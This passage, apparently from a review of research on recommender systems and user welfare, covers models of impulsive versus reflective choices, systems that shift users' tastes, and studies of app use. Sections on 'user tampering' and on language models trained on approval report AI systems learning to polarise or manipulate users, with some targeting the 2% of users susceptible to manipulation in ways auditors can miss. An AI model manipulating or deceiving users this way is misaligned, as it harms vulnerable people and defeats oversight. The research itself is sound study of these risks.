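If her alternative is another app, she leaves if the platform recommends only the documentary, because 3.7 is less than 5.5, and she gets an enrichment of 2. The gossip would keep her on the platform but give her an enrichment of only 1. The explainer keeps her and gives her 6, the best the platform can do.

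It must also leave the gossip off the screen. If she saw both, she would choose the gossip, and her enrichment would fall from 6 to 1. In most models an extra recommendation is harmless because the user can ignore it, but Anwar and colleagues point out that here it can do unlimited harm. Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar danger when they extend their own model to let users choose from several thumbnails. More thumbnails offer a better selection, but each one is another chance to tempt the user's impulsive self. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce too many, though they also found a case where a larger choice gave users more benefit and made them consume less.

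Now suppose that she would otherwise be studying. The explainer scores 6.0 and studying scores 4.5, so the explainer would draw her away from studying, which is worth 8, to something worth 6. The platform should let her leave, either by showing nothing or by showing the documentary, which is worth even more than studying but she won't choose. A platform that maximised engagement would count her departure as a failure.

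The platform usually won't know which alternative she has. Let s be the chance that it is the other app. Recommending the explainer gives her 6 in either case, while recommending nothing gives her 2s + 8(1 − s), or 8 − 6s. The explainer is better if s is greater than one-third. Even for the same woman and the same catalogue, the best recommendation therefore depends on what she would do without it, and a platform's own records contain little information about that. Anwar and colleagues suggest finding out through brief surveys about people's time off the platform.

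### Why one round at a time is enough

Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform doesn't need to plan many rounds ahead in case a good recommendation today spoils a better opportunity tomorrow. The best policy is "greedy", meaning that in each round the platform recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round, allowing for the chance that the user does something else.

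Two features of the model make this work. The user always picks the option with the highest choice score, so showing her a list has the same effect as showing her only its top-scoring item. An item leaves the catalogue only when she consumes it, so one she passes over is still available later.

The proof rearranges the order of recommendations. Suppose a plan opens with a different item from the greedy plan and is greedy from then on. Moving that item back to its place in the greedy order can't lower the total expected enrichment. If the greedy plan would reach the item anyway, the user consumes the same things in a different order, and the total doesn't change. If the rounds would run out first, the greedy plan replaces it with an item that has at least as much expected enrichment. The result is obvious for a single round, and this argument extends it to two rounds, then three, and so on.

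The theorem assumes that the platform knows every u and v, the user's λ, and the probability of each outside option, and is uncertain only about which option she has today. It also assumes that an item's enrichment doesn't depend on what she has already consumed. That is roughly true of films but not of lessons. A lesson on the past tense is worth little to someone who knows no verbs, so a dull vocabulary lesson may be the right start even if something else would give her more today. A teaching platform would have to plan ahead after all. Anwar and colleagues say that the model fits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as it appears on screen.

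### What the tests measured

To use this policy, a platform has to separate enrichment from temptation, and it can observe neither. Anwar and colleagues propose combining what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, on the assumption that enrichment carries more weight in ratings than in choices. Suppose its weight in ratings is 0.8. The documentary then gets a rating score of 8.2, the explainer 6.0 and the gossip 2.6, which reverses the order of the choice scores. The documentary's two scores give two equations:

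0.3u + 0.7v = 3.7

0.8u + 0.2v = 8.2

Solving the two equations gives u = 10 and v = 1. In practice the platform doesn't know the weights either, and must estimate them from patterns across many users and items. If the weights were equal, the two equations would be the same, and ratings would add no information beyond clicks.

In a simulation with 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options, the method produced more enrichment over 50 rounds than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone, even when it had to estimate everything from past data. When the platform's items were on average more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks or temptation also beat recommending by ratings or enrichment, because it kept people away from those less enriching alternatives. The paper gives the example of a person who would otherwise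 gamble online. He would ignore a lecture on language models but might watch cat videos, and would do better still with a popular science show such as *MythBusters*.

The simulated users chose according to the model, and the simulation assigned their enrichment values. A method built on the correct model of its users should outperform the alternatives. The simulation therefore shows that the estimation can work if the model is true, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare.

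A second test used data from MovieLens, a film-rating website that has published 32 million ratings. The data do not record which films people were offered and turned down, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the recommendations people might have seen and treated films outside their sample as outside options. They also assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, so "enrichment" here meant whatever the ratings measured. After fitting the model, they simulated 50 rounds of choices, and their method again performed best. They describe this as proof that it works for "real items by real users". The ratings were real, but nobody watched a film because the method recommended it.

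### When patience gives both benefit and engagement

Clicks can mislead a platform even if users have no inner conflict. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) assume that people always pick the option that is best for them. The platform in their model recommends two items per visit. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while a few users love niche items and the rest dislike them. Engagement is whether the user picks either item, so a favourite and a passable choice count the same.

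If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing those items. With the value of popular items set at 1, users offered two of them choose one of them about 84% of the time. Showing a fan a niche item she loves can only raise that to 100%, even though her benefit from it has no upper limit. The platform also has to give everyone else a worse selection for a while to find her.

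An alternative policy starts by showing one item of each type. It updates the probability that the user is a fan after each visit, and switches to two popular items if that probability falls below its starting point. The table compares the results with those of always showing popular items. Patience here is the weight the platform gives to each visit relative to the one before it.

| Patience | Change in engagement | Change in benefit |
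|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The platform loses clicks only while it is experimenting, but the fans it finds keep benefiting on every later visit. A very patient platform therefore gets almost all the engagement and almost all the benefit it could have had.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the model's assumption that fans enjoy niche items more when fans are rarer. If 1% of users are fans, each of them values a niche item at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item. The average benefit rises by half because these few people gain a lot, while everyone else loses slightly during the experiment. The figures in the table are for the limit where fans are vanishingly rare and so keen on niche items that the platform can rule a user out the first time she passes one over. The formulas imply that the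 experiment lasts about 1.1 visits for a typical user. Nobody could discover that quickly whether a beginner would come to love Spanish. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a smoother spread of tastes, with a platform that did not know the spread in advance. They found the same pattern when few people liked niche items, but not across the whole range of tastes they tried.

They leave inconsistent preferences to later work. Patience in their model helps a platform discover what people like, but it would not help someone who keeps choosing gossip and wishes she didn't.

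### Steering an algorithm by one's own behaviour

She could try to retrain the recommender by refusing the gossip. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) examines how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In his model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The platform responds to users' behaviour in whatever way maximises engagement.

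One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention for longer and distract her. If she plays the singer, she enjoys it and encourages the platform to offer more. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time but may get calm music from then on. Other listeners affect how hard this is. When enough of them like the singer, she can't change the platform's default with an occasional refusal, and has to refuse consistently. That is worth doing only if she looks further ahead than this number of recommendations:

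r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is her reward from calm music and r(a) is her reward from the singer. If they are 10 and 8, the threshold is five. By refusing, she gives up 8 now and gains 2 on each later occasion, so she needs four more rounds to break even. If the rewards are 10 and 9, the threshold rises to ten, and if they are 10 and 2, it is just over one. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. Users who don't look far enough ahead give in, and the platform continues to serve its own objective.

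A button that signals lack of interest can help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose calm music holds her attention for half as long as the singer does, and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1. The threshold in the first case then falls from 5 to 3.5. Because she can use the button to show the platform what she wants, she can sometimes play the singer without misleading it. Ekstrand and Willemsen complain that users can only take or leave what a system gives them. In this model, the harm from that restriction can be measured, and adding a button is an easy way to reduce it.

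Shirali assumes that users know their rewards and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. But someone who has just started learning Spanish doesn't know what the tenth lesson will be worth to her, so she may not know which recommendations to refuse. The button also helps only if the platform acts when users press it.

### Whether value and temptation come apart

All of these models except the popular-versus-niche one separate what benefits a person from what draws her in. Psychologists disagree about whether minds work like this. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which social media sessions people will regret, says that recent neuroscience most strongly supports an account of self-control in which a person makes a single estimate of value at each moment, rather than one in which two systems compete. The estimate combines the reward she expects, the effort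 required and what she would give up. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) keeps the two systems, but its measure of what attracts the impulsive one can include an option's usefulness along with its salience and familiarity. If that is right, temptation and enrichment overlap, and a click is partly evidence of benefit.

Anwar and colleagues could accept much of this, since they take no position on inner selves and need only a gap between what people choose and what they want overall. Surveys in which users regret their time online suggest this gap exists. But the single-value account would change what a designer should do. If effort and circumstances help determine the choice, temptation depends on the moment as well as the item. Suppose λ is 0.3 late at night but 0.7 at breakfast. In the morning the documentary scores 7.3, ahead of the explainer at 6.0, the other app at 3.5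 and the gossip at 3.4, so the platform should recommend the documentary it was right to hold back the night before. A company that treated her late-night choices as a fixed trait would miss this. It might do better to ask her when she wants to study, or to make the lesson easier to start.

Even if people do have two separable values, the mathematics can't establish which one should count. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt the reflective self's perspective, a step that Infante and colleagues criticised in economics. Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, and say that users given the choice would always pick it over an engagement-based one. That follows only if the reflective self makes the choice, and they did not ask any users. Offering users the choice would be a good way to test the claim, and would give the system some of the endorsement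 that an inferred goal lacks.

Ratings are plausibly more reflective than choices, because rating something usually takes more thought than clicking on it. Anwar and colleagues rely on this assumption but do not test it. Like "worth my time" answers, ratings may reflect what people feel they ought to approve of. They may also be impulsive, since a viewer might give the gossip five stars while still laughing. People also rate only what they have consumed, so a documentary that nobody opens gets no ratings.

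If the assumption fails, the method could make matters worse. Suppose people give enrichment a weight of only 0.3 when they rate, just as they do when they choose, and the platform treats their ratings as pure enrichment. It would then score the gossip at 6.6 and the documentary at 3.7, and recommend the gossip as more enriching. Researchers could look for this error by asking people to rate the same items again a month later.

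## Formal models of systems that change their users

In the models in the previous section, each user's tastes are fixed. In practice, watching something for a month can change how much a person likes it. A preference shift is a change in what someone wants caused by what a system has shown them. Preference shifts complicate the idea of serving long-term goals, because by the time a person reaches a goal, they may want different things than when they set it.

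People often confuse looking further ahead with serving the user's own goal. A platform that maximises visits over the next year looks further ahead than one that maximises clicks tonight, but it may not serve its users' goals, just as a casino can cultivate its regulars without serving theirs. A language app can serve a learner's goal while planning only five minutes ahead, if it picks the exercise she most needs now. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the recommender industry confused the two when platforms turned from clicks and views to "long-term value", which they measured mostly by retention or sustained engagement.

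### Inferring benefit from return visits

There is a more careful argument for using retention. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), start from the impulsive and reflective selves of Kleinberg and colleagues, but look at when people come back instead of how long they stay. They assume that a moreish session draws someone back soon and then loses its pull, while a useful session keeps bringing her back for longer. Her rate of visiting at any moment is:

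Visit rate = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit without the influence of past visits, and t is the time since each past visit. A session's moreishness directly triggers α₁ further visits on average, and its usefulness triggers α₂. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, and β₁ is larger, so the effect of moreishness fades faster.

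Suppose a session of gossip has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and a language lesson has the reverse. With β₁ at 4 and β₂ at 1, as in the paper's simulations, and time measured in days, the two sessions add these amounts to her visit rate:

| Time since the session | Gossip (visits per day) | Lesson (visits per day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

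Each session triggers half a return visit in total, on average, so counting return visits can't distinguish the sessions, but the timing of those visits can. After about 11 hours, the lesson is more likely than the other session to trigger a visit.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a platform can recover both effects from the timing of visits alone, provided that the effects fade at different rates and the user sees a sufficiently varied range of items. What she sees also can't depend on when she visited before, so the proof doesn't cover a recommender that updates her feed after each visit. The method may need a great deal of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike,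 though the platform would then learn what is useful to a group rather than to her in particular.

On this simulated data, ranking by the recovered usefulness gave users the most benefit possible. Ranking by a blend of usefulness and moreishness gave them almost half that when the two conflicted even slightly. However, the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. The most important assumption is that the pull that fades slowly reflects usefulness and the one that fades quickly reflects moreishness. The mathematics separates the two pulls but doesn't show that the slow one is a benefit.

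Habit can easily break that link. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and their estimates of what the user finds useful become very poor when the two effects fade equally fast. A learner who opens her app every night for a year to protect a streak would appear to get lasting value from it. Lock-in is less misleading if it is unrelated to the content. If she returns because all her friends use the platform, the model can attribute those visits to μ rather than to any item. But a badge that takes six months of particular lessons to earn would make those lessons look useful.

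The method can also undervalue success. A lesson that lets a learner hold a conversation in Spanish may end her need for the app, and the model would count her departure against the lesson. Agarwal and colleagues reply that earlier research found a positive correlation between usefulness and long-term retention, so return visits should roughly track usefulness across many users. That is more plausible for a news site than for a course people are supposed to finish. They also warn against simply maximising daily active users, since a platform could do that by making sessions moreish enough that people keep returning.

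### Why planning ahead can change tastes

In an invented example, a recommender shows a user either lectures or short clips each month, aiming to maximise the total of her monthly ratings. At first she rates lectures 6 and clips 4. Lectures don't change her tastes, but after a month of clips she rates clips 9 and lectures 2.

If the system plans one month ahead, it shows lectures, because 6 is more than 4. If it plans two months ahead, it shows clips, which get 4 and then 9, for a total of 13 against 12. Over a year the gap is much larger:

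| Twelve months of | Ratings at the time | Starting ratings | Changed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 72 | 72 | 24 |
| Clips | 103 | 48 | 108 |

The total of 103 comes from one month rated 4 and eleven months rated 9. By her original ratings, the same year of clips totals only 48. Nobody told the system to change her tastes, but changing them was the best way to get high ratings.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. A reward function is a rule that scores each outcome. Most methods for training AI to do what people want assume that a person has one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues allow it to change, including in response to the system's actions. They consider a user who has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that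 a system that maximises the ratings the user gives at the time will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the user's average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it (9 against 6 in the example).

Stopping the system from planning ahead would have protected this user, but it doesn't always work. Clickbait raises clicks immediately but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system optimised only for the next click will choose it. Optimising over a longer horizon would take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also counts the later losses when influence backfires. Which effect is larger depends on the product.

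### Incentives that a training method can reveal

A company can start changing its users without altering its objective or its planning horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its user base becomes more predictable, either through changes in individuals' interests or through the departure of people whose interests are harder to predict. The incentive to make users more predictable is "hidden" if the software does not act on it, and a new training method may cause the software to start doing so.

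One study tested a method that trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In its simulated news site, seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Compared with ordinary training, the method reached high accuracy sooner, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. The method kept copies that happened to change their users in ways that made their predictions more accurate, because those copies scored well.

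Krueger and colleagues stress that they built some drift into the simulation, and they found that the training method increased it. The increase appeared only in models with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate models could not exploit the incentive. They also tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from users it had changed. This worked in two very simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

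Companies may do something similar by hand. A product team that runs several versions of a feed for three months and keeps the one with the best figures could select a version that changed its users, even if each version optimised only for the next click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give a more direct demonstration in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. In their simulation of political recommendations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because users then engaged more reliably with later ones that matched their new opinions. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. Because the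 users were also simulated, the result shows that a recommender can learn to do this, but not how often real platforms do.

### The piano pupil

The word "tampering" implies that the influence is wrong, but wrongful influence is hard to define. The same figures used for lectures and clips could describe a piano pupil who rates easy arrangements of film tunes 6 and Bach 4. After a month of Bach with a good teacher, she rates Bach 9 and the arrangements 2. By her starting ratings, a year of film tunes is worth 72 and a year of Bach 48, so a system that froze those ratings would rule out the teaching she came for. She is an aspirant in Callard's sense, and her taste ought to change.

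The numbers are the same as before, so no formula that uses only these numbers can rate the piano teacher's influence as good and the recommender's as bad. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad to see conspiracy content. The same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would welcome.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trace a causal path from a recommendation, through the user's hidden opinions, to the system's later reward. The path matters because behaviour alone may not reveal what has changed. In one of their examples, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photographs. But teaching software designed to maximise next month's test score also earns its reward by changing what a pupil knows. Restricting the definition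 to systems that maximise engagement would exclude this software, but it would also exclude the clips recommender, which maximised ratings. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "manipulate", which needs an independent account, such as the hidden influence described by Susser and colleagues.

Unlike the viewer, the pupil asked to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their models can represent such a wish only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change itself. If the pupil scored coming to love Bach at 30 points, the year of Bach would total 78 by her starting standards, more than the film tunes. If the viewer scored becoming hooked on clips at minus 30, the total for the clips would fall from 48 to 18. A company would have to ask people for these scores before it started to influence them, because afterwards their answers might reflect that influence.

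### Penalising preference shifts

A cautious designer who hasn't asked users what they want could still penalise changes in their tastes that look unusual. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model on users' past choices to forecast how their tastes would develop under a new recommender, before anyone uses it. The designer then compares those forecasts with "safe shifts", developments the designer has some reason to trust.

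The paper uses two such baselines, the user's starting tastes and the tastes she would develop if she saw a random selection, which stands in for having no recommender. The penalised system scores the items she chooses by her tastes at the time and by each baseline, and maximises the sum of the three scores. If the viewer's tastes would not have changed by themselves, a year of clips scores 103 + 48 + 48 = 199 and a year of lectures scores 72 + 72 + 72 = 216, so the system now recommends the lectures.

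In the paper's simulation, the penalty had a similar effect on a recommender that planned ahead:

| Engagement judged by | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random selection | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system pushed users towards one narrow set of tastes, and what they ended up consuming had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. These results come from training on the simulated users themselves, but training on the forecasting model gave similar ones. This matters because a real company could not observe its users' tastes directly.

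The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company would certainly notice. They designed the simulation so that a system that plans ahead could gain by shifting users' tastes, and they point out that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs on real platforms. As expected, the penalised system did better on the two baselines, because it was trained to.

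The same penalty would keep the piano pupil on film tunes, with a score of 216 against 199. The paper warns against a recommender that actively works to stop people's tastes from changing, and says its list of safe shifts is conservative and will flag some harmless changes. For teaching, a better baseline might be how tastes develop among pupils who chose to learn and were later glad they did, though pupils who finish a course are a biased sample.

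### Eight answers to whose ratings count

The 2024 paper compared eight possible objectives. The table applies them to the lectures and clips, on the assumption that the user's tastes would not change on their own and that she would otherwise read novels, which she rates at 5.5 a month throughout.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she holds each month | Clips |
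| Final | Those she holds at the end, applied to the whole year | Clips |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Lectures |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have held without the system | Lectures |
| Constrained real-time | Those she holds each month, but the system may not change them | Lectures |
| Myopic | This month's only | Lectures |
| Privileged | One set, picked by the designer | Depends on the designer |
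| ParetoUD | Every set she might come to hold | Neither |

ParetoUD accepts a plan only if, under every set of ratings, it is at least as good as having no system. Without the system, she would spend the year reading novels, which scores 66. To match that score, a plan must include at least nine months of lectures under her starting ratings, but no more than six under her changed ratings. No mix of novels and lectures meets both conditions, so the system leaves her reading novels.

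The same example applies to the piano pupil if Bach replaces clips and film tunes replace lectures. A system whose objective leads it to teach her Bach would also get the viewer hooked on clips, while one whose objective leads it to protect the viewer would stop the pupil from learning. A system with the privileged objective can get both cases right, but only because the designer has decided in advance which tastes are better.

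Using the initial ratings can leave a user worse off, though they might seem the natural choice for a system that serves stated goals. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial ratings would motivate him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable he was. Someone who decides in January to learn Spanish should therefore be able to drop the goal in March. Asking her every month whether she still wants to learn it helps, though by then the system may have influenced her answer.

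Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. However, friends can usually talk about what is happening, and most recommenders don't allow that.

### Language models trained on approval

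The same problem arises with chatbots. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues compare this method to the "final" objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. Answers could earn approval by flattering people, sounding confident or leaving out awkward facts.

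Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving acceptably towards everyone else. This targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. At 2%, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

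More safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The experimenters decided how susceptible users would respond, so the 2% figure can't be used to estimate how many real people are vulnerable or how strongly they would react. Still, the experiments show that good average behaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour towards everyone.

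Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training systems on what people prefer in the moment while neglecting the later consequences. They extend the concern from people's tastes to their abilities. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. They also cite research suggesting that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. Someone can lose a skill without any change in what they want, so a penalty on preference shifts would not cover that loss.

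Denton and colleagues' position paper has no experiments of its own and does not propose a formula. They want developers to balance immediate usefulness against long-term well-being without imposing one fixed idea of welfare, and to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values. They accept that this raises questions of paternalism. They also note that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are hard to run at scale, and that the findings are difficult to attribute to a particular behaviour of the model. A company can learn in seconds that a pupil liked an answer, but it would need months and a comparison group to learn whether she would have understood more without it.

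## What people report about their own use

The formal models assume a gap between what people choose and what they would want on reflection. To find out whether real people have this gap, researchers need a record of what someone did and a separate measure of what she wanted. The second is harder to get because survey answers usually have no consequences for the person giving them. The most informative studies therefore tie the answer to something that matters to her, such as a place in a rental queue, a locked app or money.

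### Films people order and films they watch

Quickflix, an Australian company, used to rent out DVDs by post. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee, kept up to three discs for as long as they liked, and listed the films they wanted next. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analysed four months of rentals by 4,474 of these customers. Customers rented films to watch on some future evening, and the order in which they returned the discs showed roughly which ones they chose to watch first.

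To compare the films, 145 American volunteers rated samples of them as "should" films, whose benefits are mostly long-term, and "want" films, whose benefits are mostly short-term. The researchers then used genre, age and other features to estimate a score for each of the 17,258 films in the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, had the highest "should" score. The researchers estimated that the same customer would keep it about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

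Customers also changed their minds about the order. When they rented two films in a row, they returned them in reverse order 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film, and 11.3% if it was more of a "want" film. The difference is small, and the counts imply that in about 45% of the reversals the customer brought the "should" film forward. Milkman and colleagues think the true effect is larger, because some customers had already watched the first disc when the second arrived and so couldn't swap them.

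Someone who is rarely in the mood for a documentary, but values it highly when she is, could be sensible to keep one on the shelf. But Milkman and colleagues found that customers delayed "should" films less as they gained experience, without ordering fewer of them, which looks more like correcting a mistake. This argument is good but not decisive, because experience might also teach people when they will be in the mood. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 121 people why they had returned films out of order. About 65% said the "want" film was more appealing at the time, and 31% said they were saving the other one for the right mood. A recommender that treated every unwatched documentary as a failure of willpower would be wrong about some of the people who were waiting for the right mood.

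### Limits and payments

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a way to act on a wish to change, which the DVD customers had never expressed. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this averaged 153 minutes a day.

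The experiment had two treatments, which the researchers assigned separately and at random. One let people set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, so nobody could loosen one mid-session, but most participants could get extra time, in many cases only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Limits were optional, but 78% of people set limits that restricted their use and still had them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to limits cut use by 22 minutes a day compared with the control group. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they had no trouble sticking to their plans.

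For three weeks, the other treatment paid people about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during those weeks, 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction suggests that using an app now makes people want to use it more later.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. In the model, someone who overcame her self-control problem would use the apps less today, which would weaken the habit and make it easier to use them less tomorrow, until her use settled at a lower level. This process raises the reduction from 22 minutes to 48, or 31% of the original use, so more than half of the headline figure comes from the model. The model assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate and that the limits removed self-control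 problems completely. The second assumption is cautious, because the full effect would be larger if the limits removed only part of the problem. Most of the alternatives the researchers tried also gave higher figures.

The 31% is an average for adults who answered an advertisement for a study of phone use in the first months of the pandemic. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits to match their stated ideal. In a later policy brief on the same data, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that merely offering the limit-setting feature would probably have had a smaller effect. They also note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, which could have changed the size of the problem.

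People differed widely. In the model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start, 42% had said they used their phones the right amount. On average, participants wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22%, keep their use of email, news and maps the same, and spend slightly more time on music and podcasts. A company that tried to reduce everyone's screen time would be pursuing a goal that many of its users don't have.

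### Staying because everyone else does

A student may also keep using an app she wishes did not exist, without any lapse of self-control, because her friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using TikTok and Instagram. As Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version, the experiments involved more than 1,000 American college students and three valuations with real money at stake. Brookings (2026) gives these averages for students who used TikTok:

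| What would happen for four weeks | Average value |
|---|---|
| The student leaves TikTok and everyone else stays | She would need to receive $55 |
| She leaves, and other students on her campus leave too | She would need to receive $39 |
| She chooses whether everyone on campus, herself included, leaves | She would pay $24 to make it happen |

The first row compares having TikTok with being left out while everyone else has it. This is the usual way to measure what a product is worth to someone, and it makes TikTok look valuable. The last row compares a campus with TikTok to a campus without it. Together, the two figures imply that being the only student without the app is about $79 worse, on average, than nobody having it. Much of the value in the first row therefore comes from avoiding exclusion rather than from enjoying the app. Users most often gave fear of missing out as their reason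 for staying.

To check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps. Students placed a clearly positive value on these even when everyone would lose them. This rules out a general dislike, but students may still have been expressing disapproval of TikTok in particular. The map questions couldn't test for that, because few people mind if their classmates use maps. Students also had some reason to treat the last question as hypothetical. The mass departure would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even more negatively, which is some evidence that the answers were sincere.

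Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this situation a "product market trap". It limits how much any recommender can help one person at a time. While a student's friends are still online, her alternatives to joining them are poor, so a daily limit could make her lonelier. She needs a way to leave with other people, like the American pledge Wait Until 8th, which Allcott and colleagues describe. Parents promise not to give their children smartphones until the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed.

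### Eight posts and ten coins

These experiments concern how much people use an app or whether they use it at all. A recommender also has to choose between posts, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines that choice. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The feed included trustworthy news, fact-checks and science, as well as conspiracy theories, unreliable news and posts from highly partisan pages. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar material they wanted in an ideal feed.

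The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. This contrast is partly a result of how Kim and colleagues chose the sample. They counted someone as having a gap if she engaged with low-quality news after the first instruction and then gave that category one coin or none, and they excluded the four people without a gap because they wanted to interview people who had one. The study therefore can't show how common such gaps are. The strictness of the one-coin threshold also depends on whether it applies to one type of post or to all the low-quality types together. Ten coins spread over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so one coin for a single type is close to an equal share, but one coin for all the low-quality types would be a clear rejection.

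The interviews are more useful for learning what people mean by a better feed. Each participant chose one of three fictional young people, described the values that person's feed should follow, and built it from 15 posts. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by total engagement. The feeds people built differed from that ranking even more than random feeds did, and most participants preferred their own. They cared most about balance and accuracy but also kept some entertainment.

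Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, imagining that they ran a company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they mistakenly picked attention-grabbing posts. Stated preferences are probably a more reliable guide to people's goals than to how to reach them. A beginner in Spanish, for example, may be sure of her goal but a poor judge of which lesson will help her reach it.

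### How far to trust the answers

People may give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this by asking participants to build a feed for someone else, but they accept that participants might reason differently about their own feeds, just as people often recommend vegetables to others more readily than they eat them. Only an experiment that ranks people's real feeds by their stated preferences could show whether they like the result.

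The phone limits are harder to dismiss as politeness. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that people sometimes accept such commitments by mistake or to please the experimenter. They reply that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used the limits most tended to report more trouble controlling their phone use. Only about 4% of those with access to limits opted out permanently. A person might set a limit once to please a researcher, but she is less likely to put up with it for three months for that reason.

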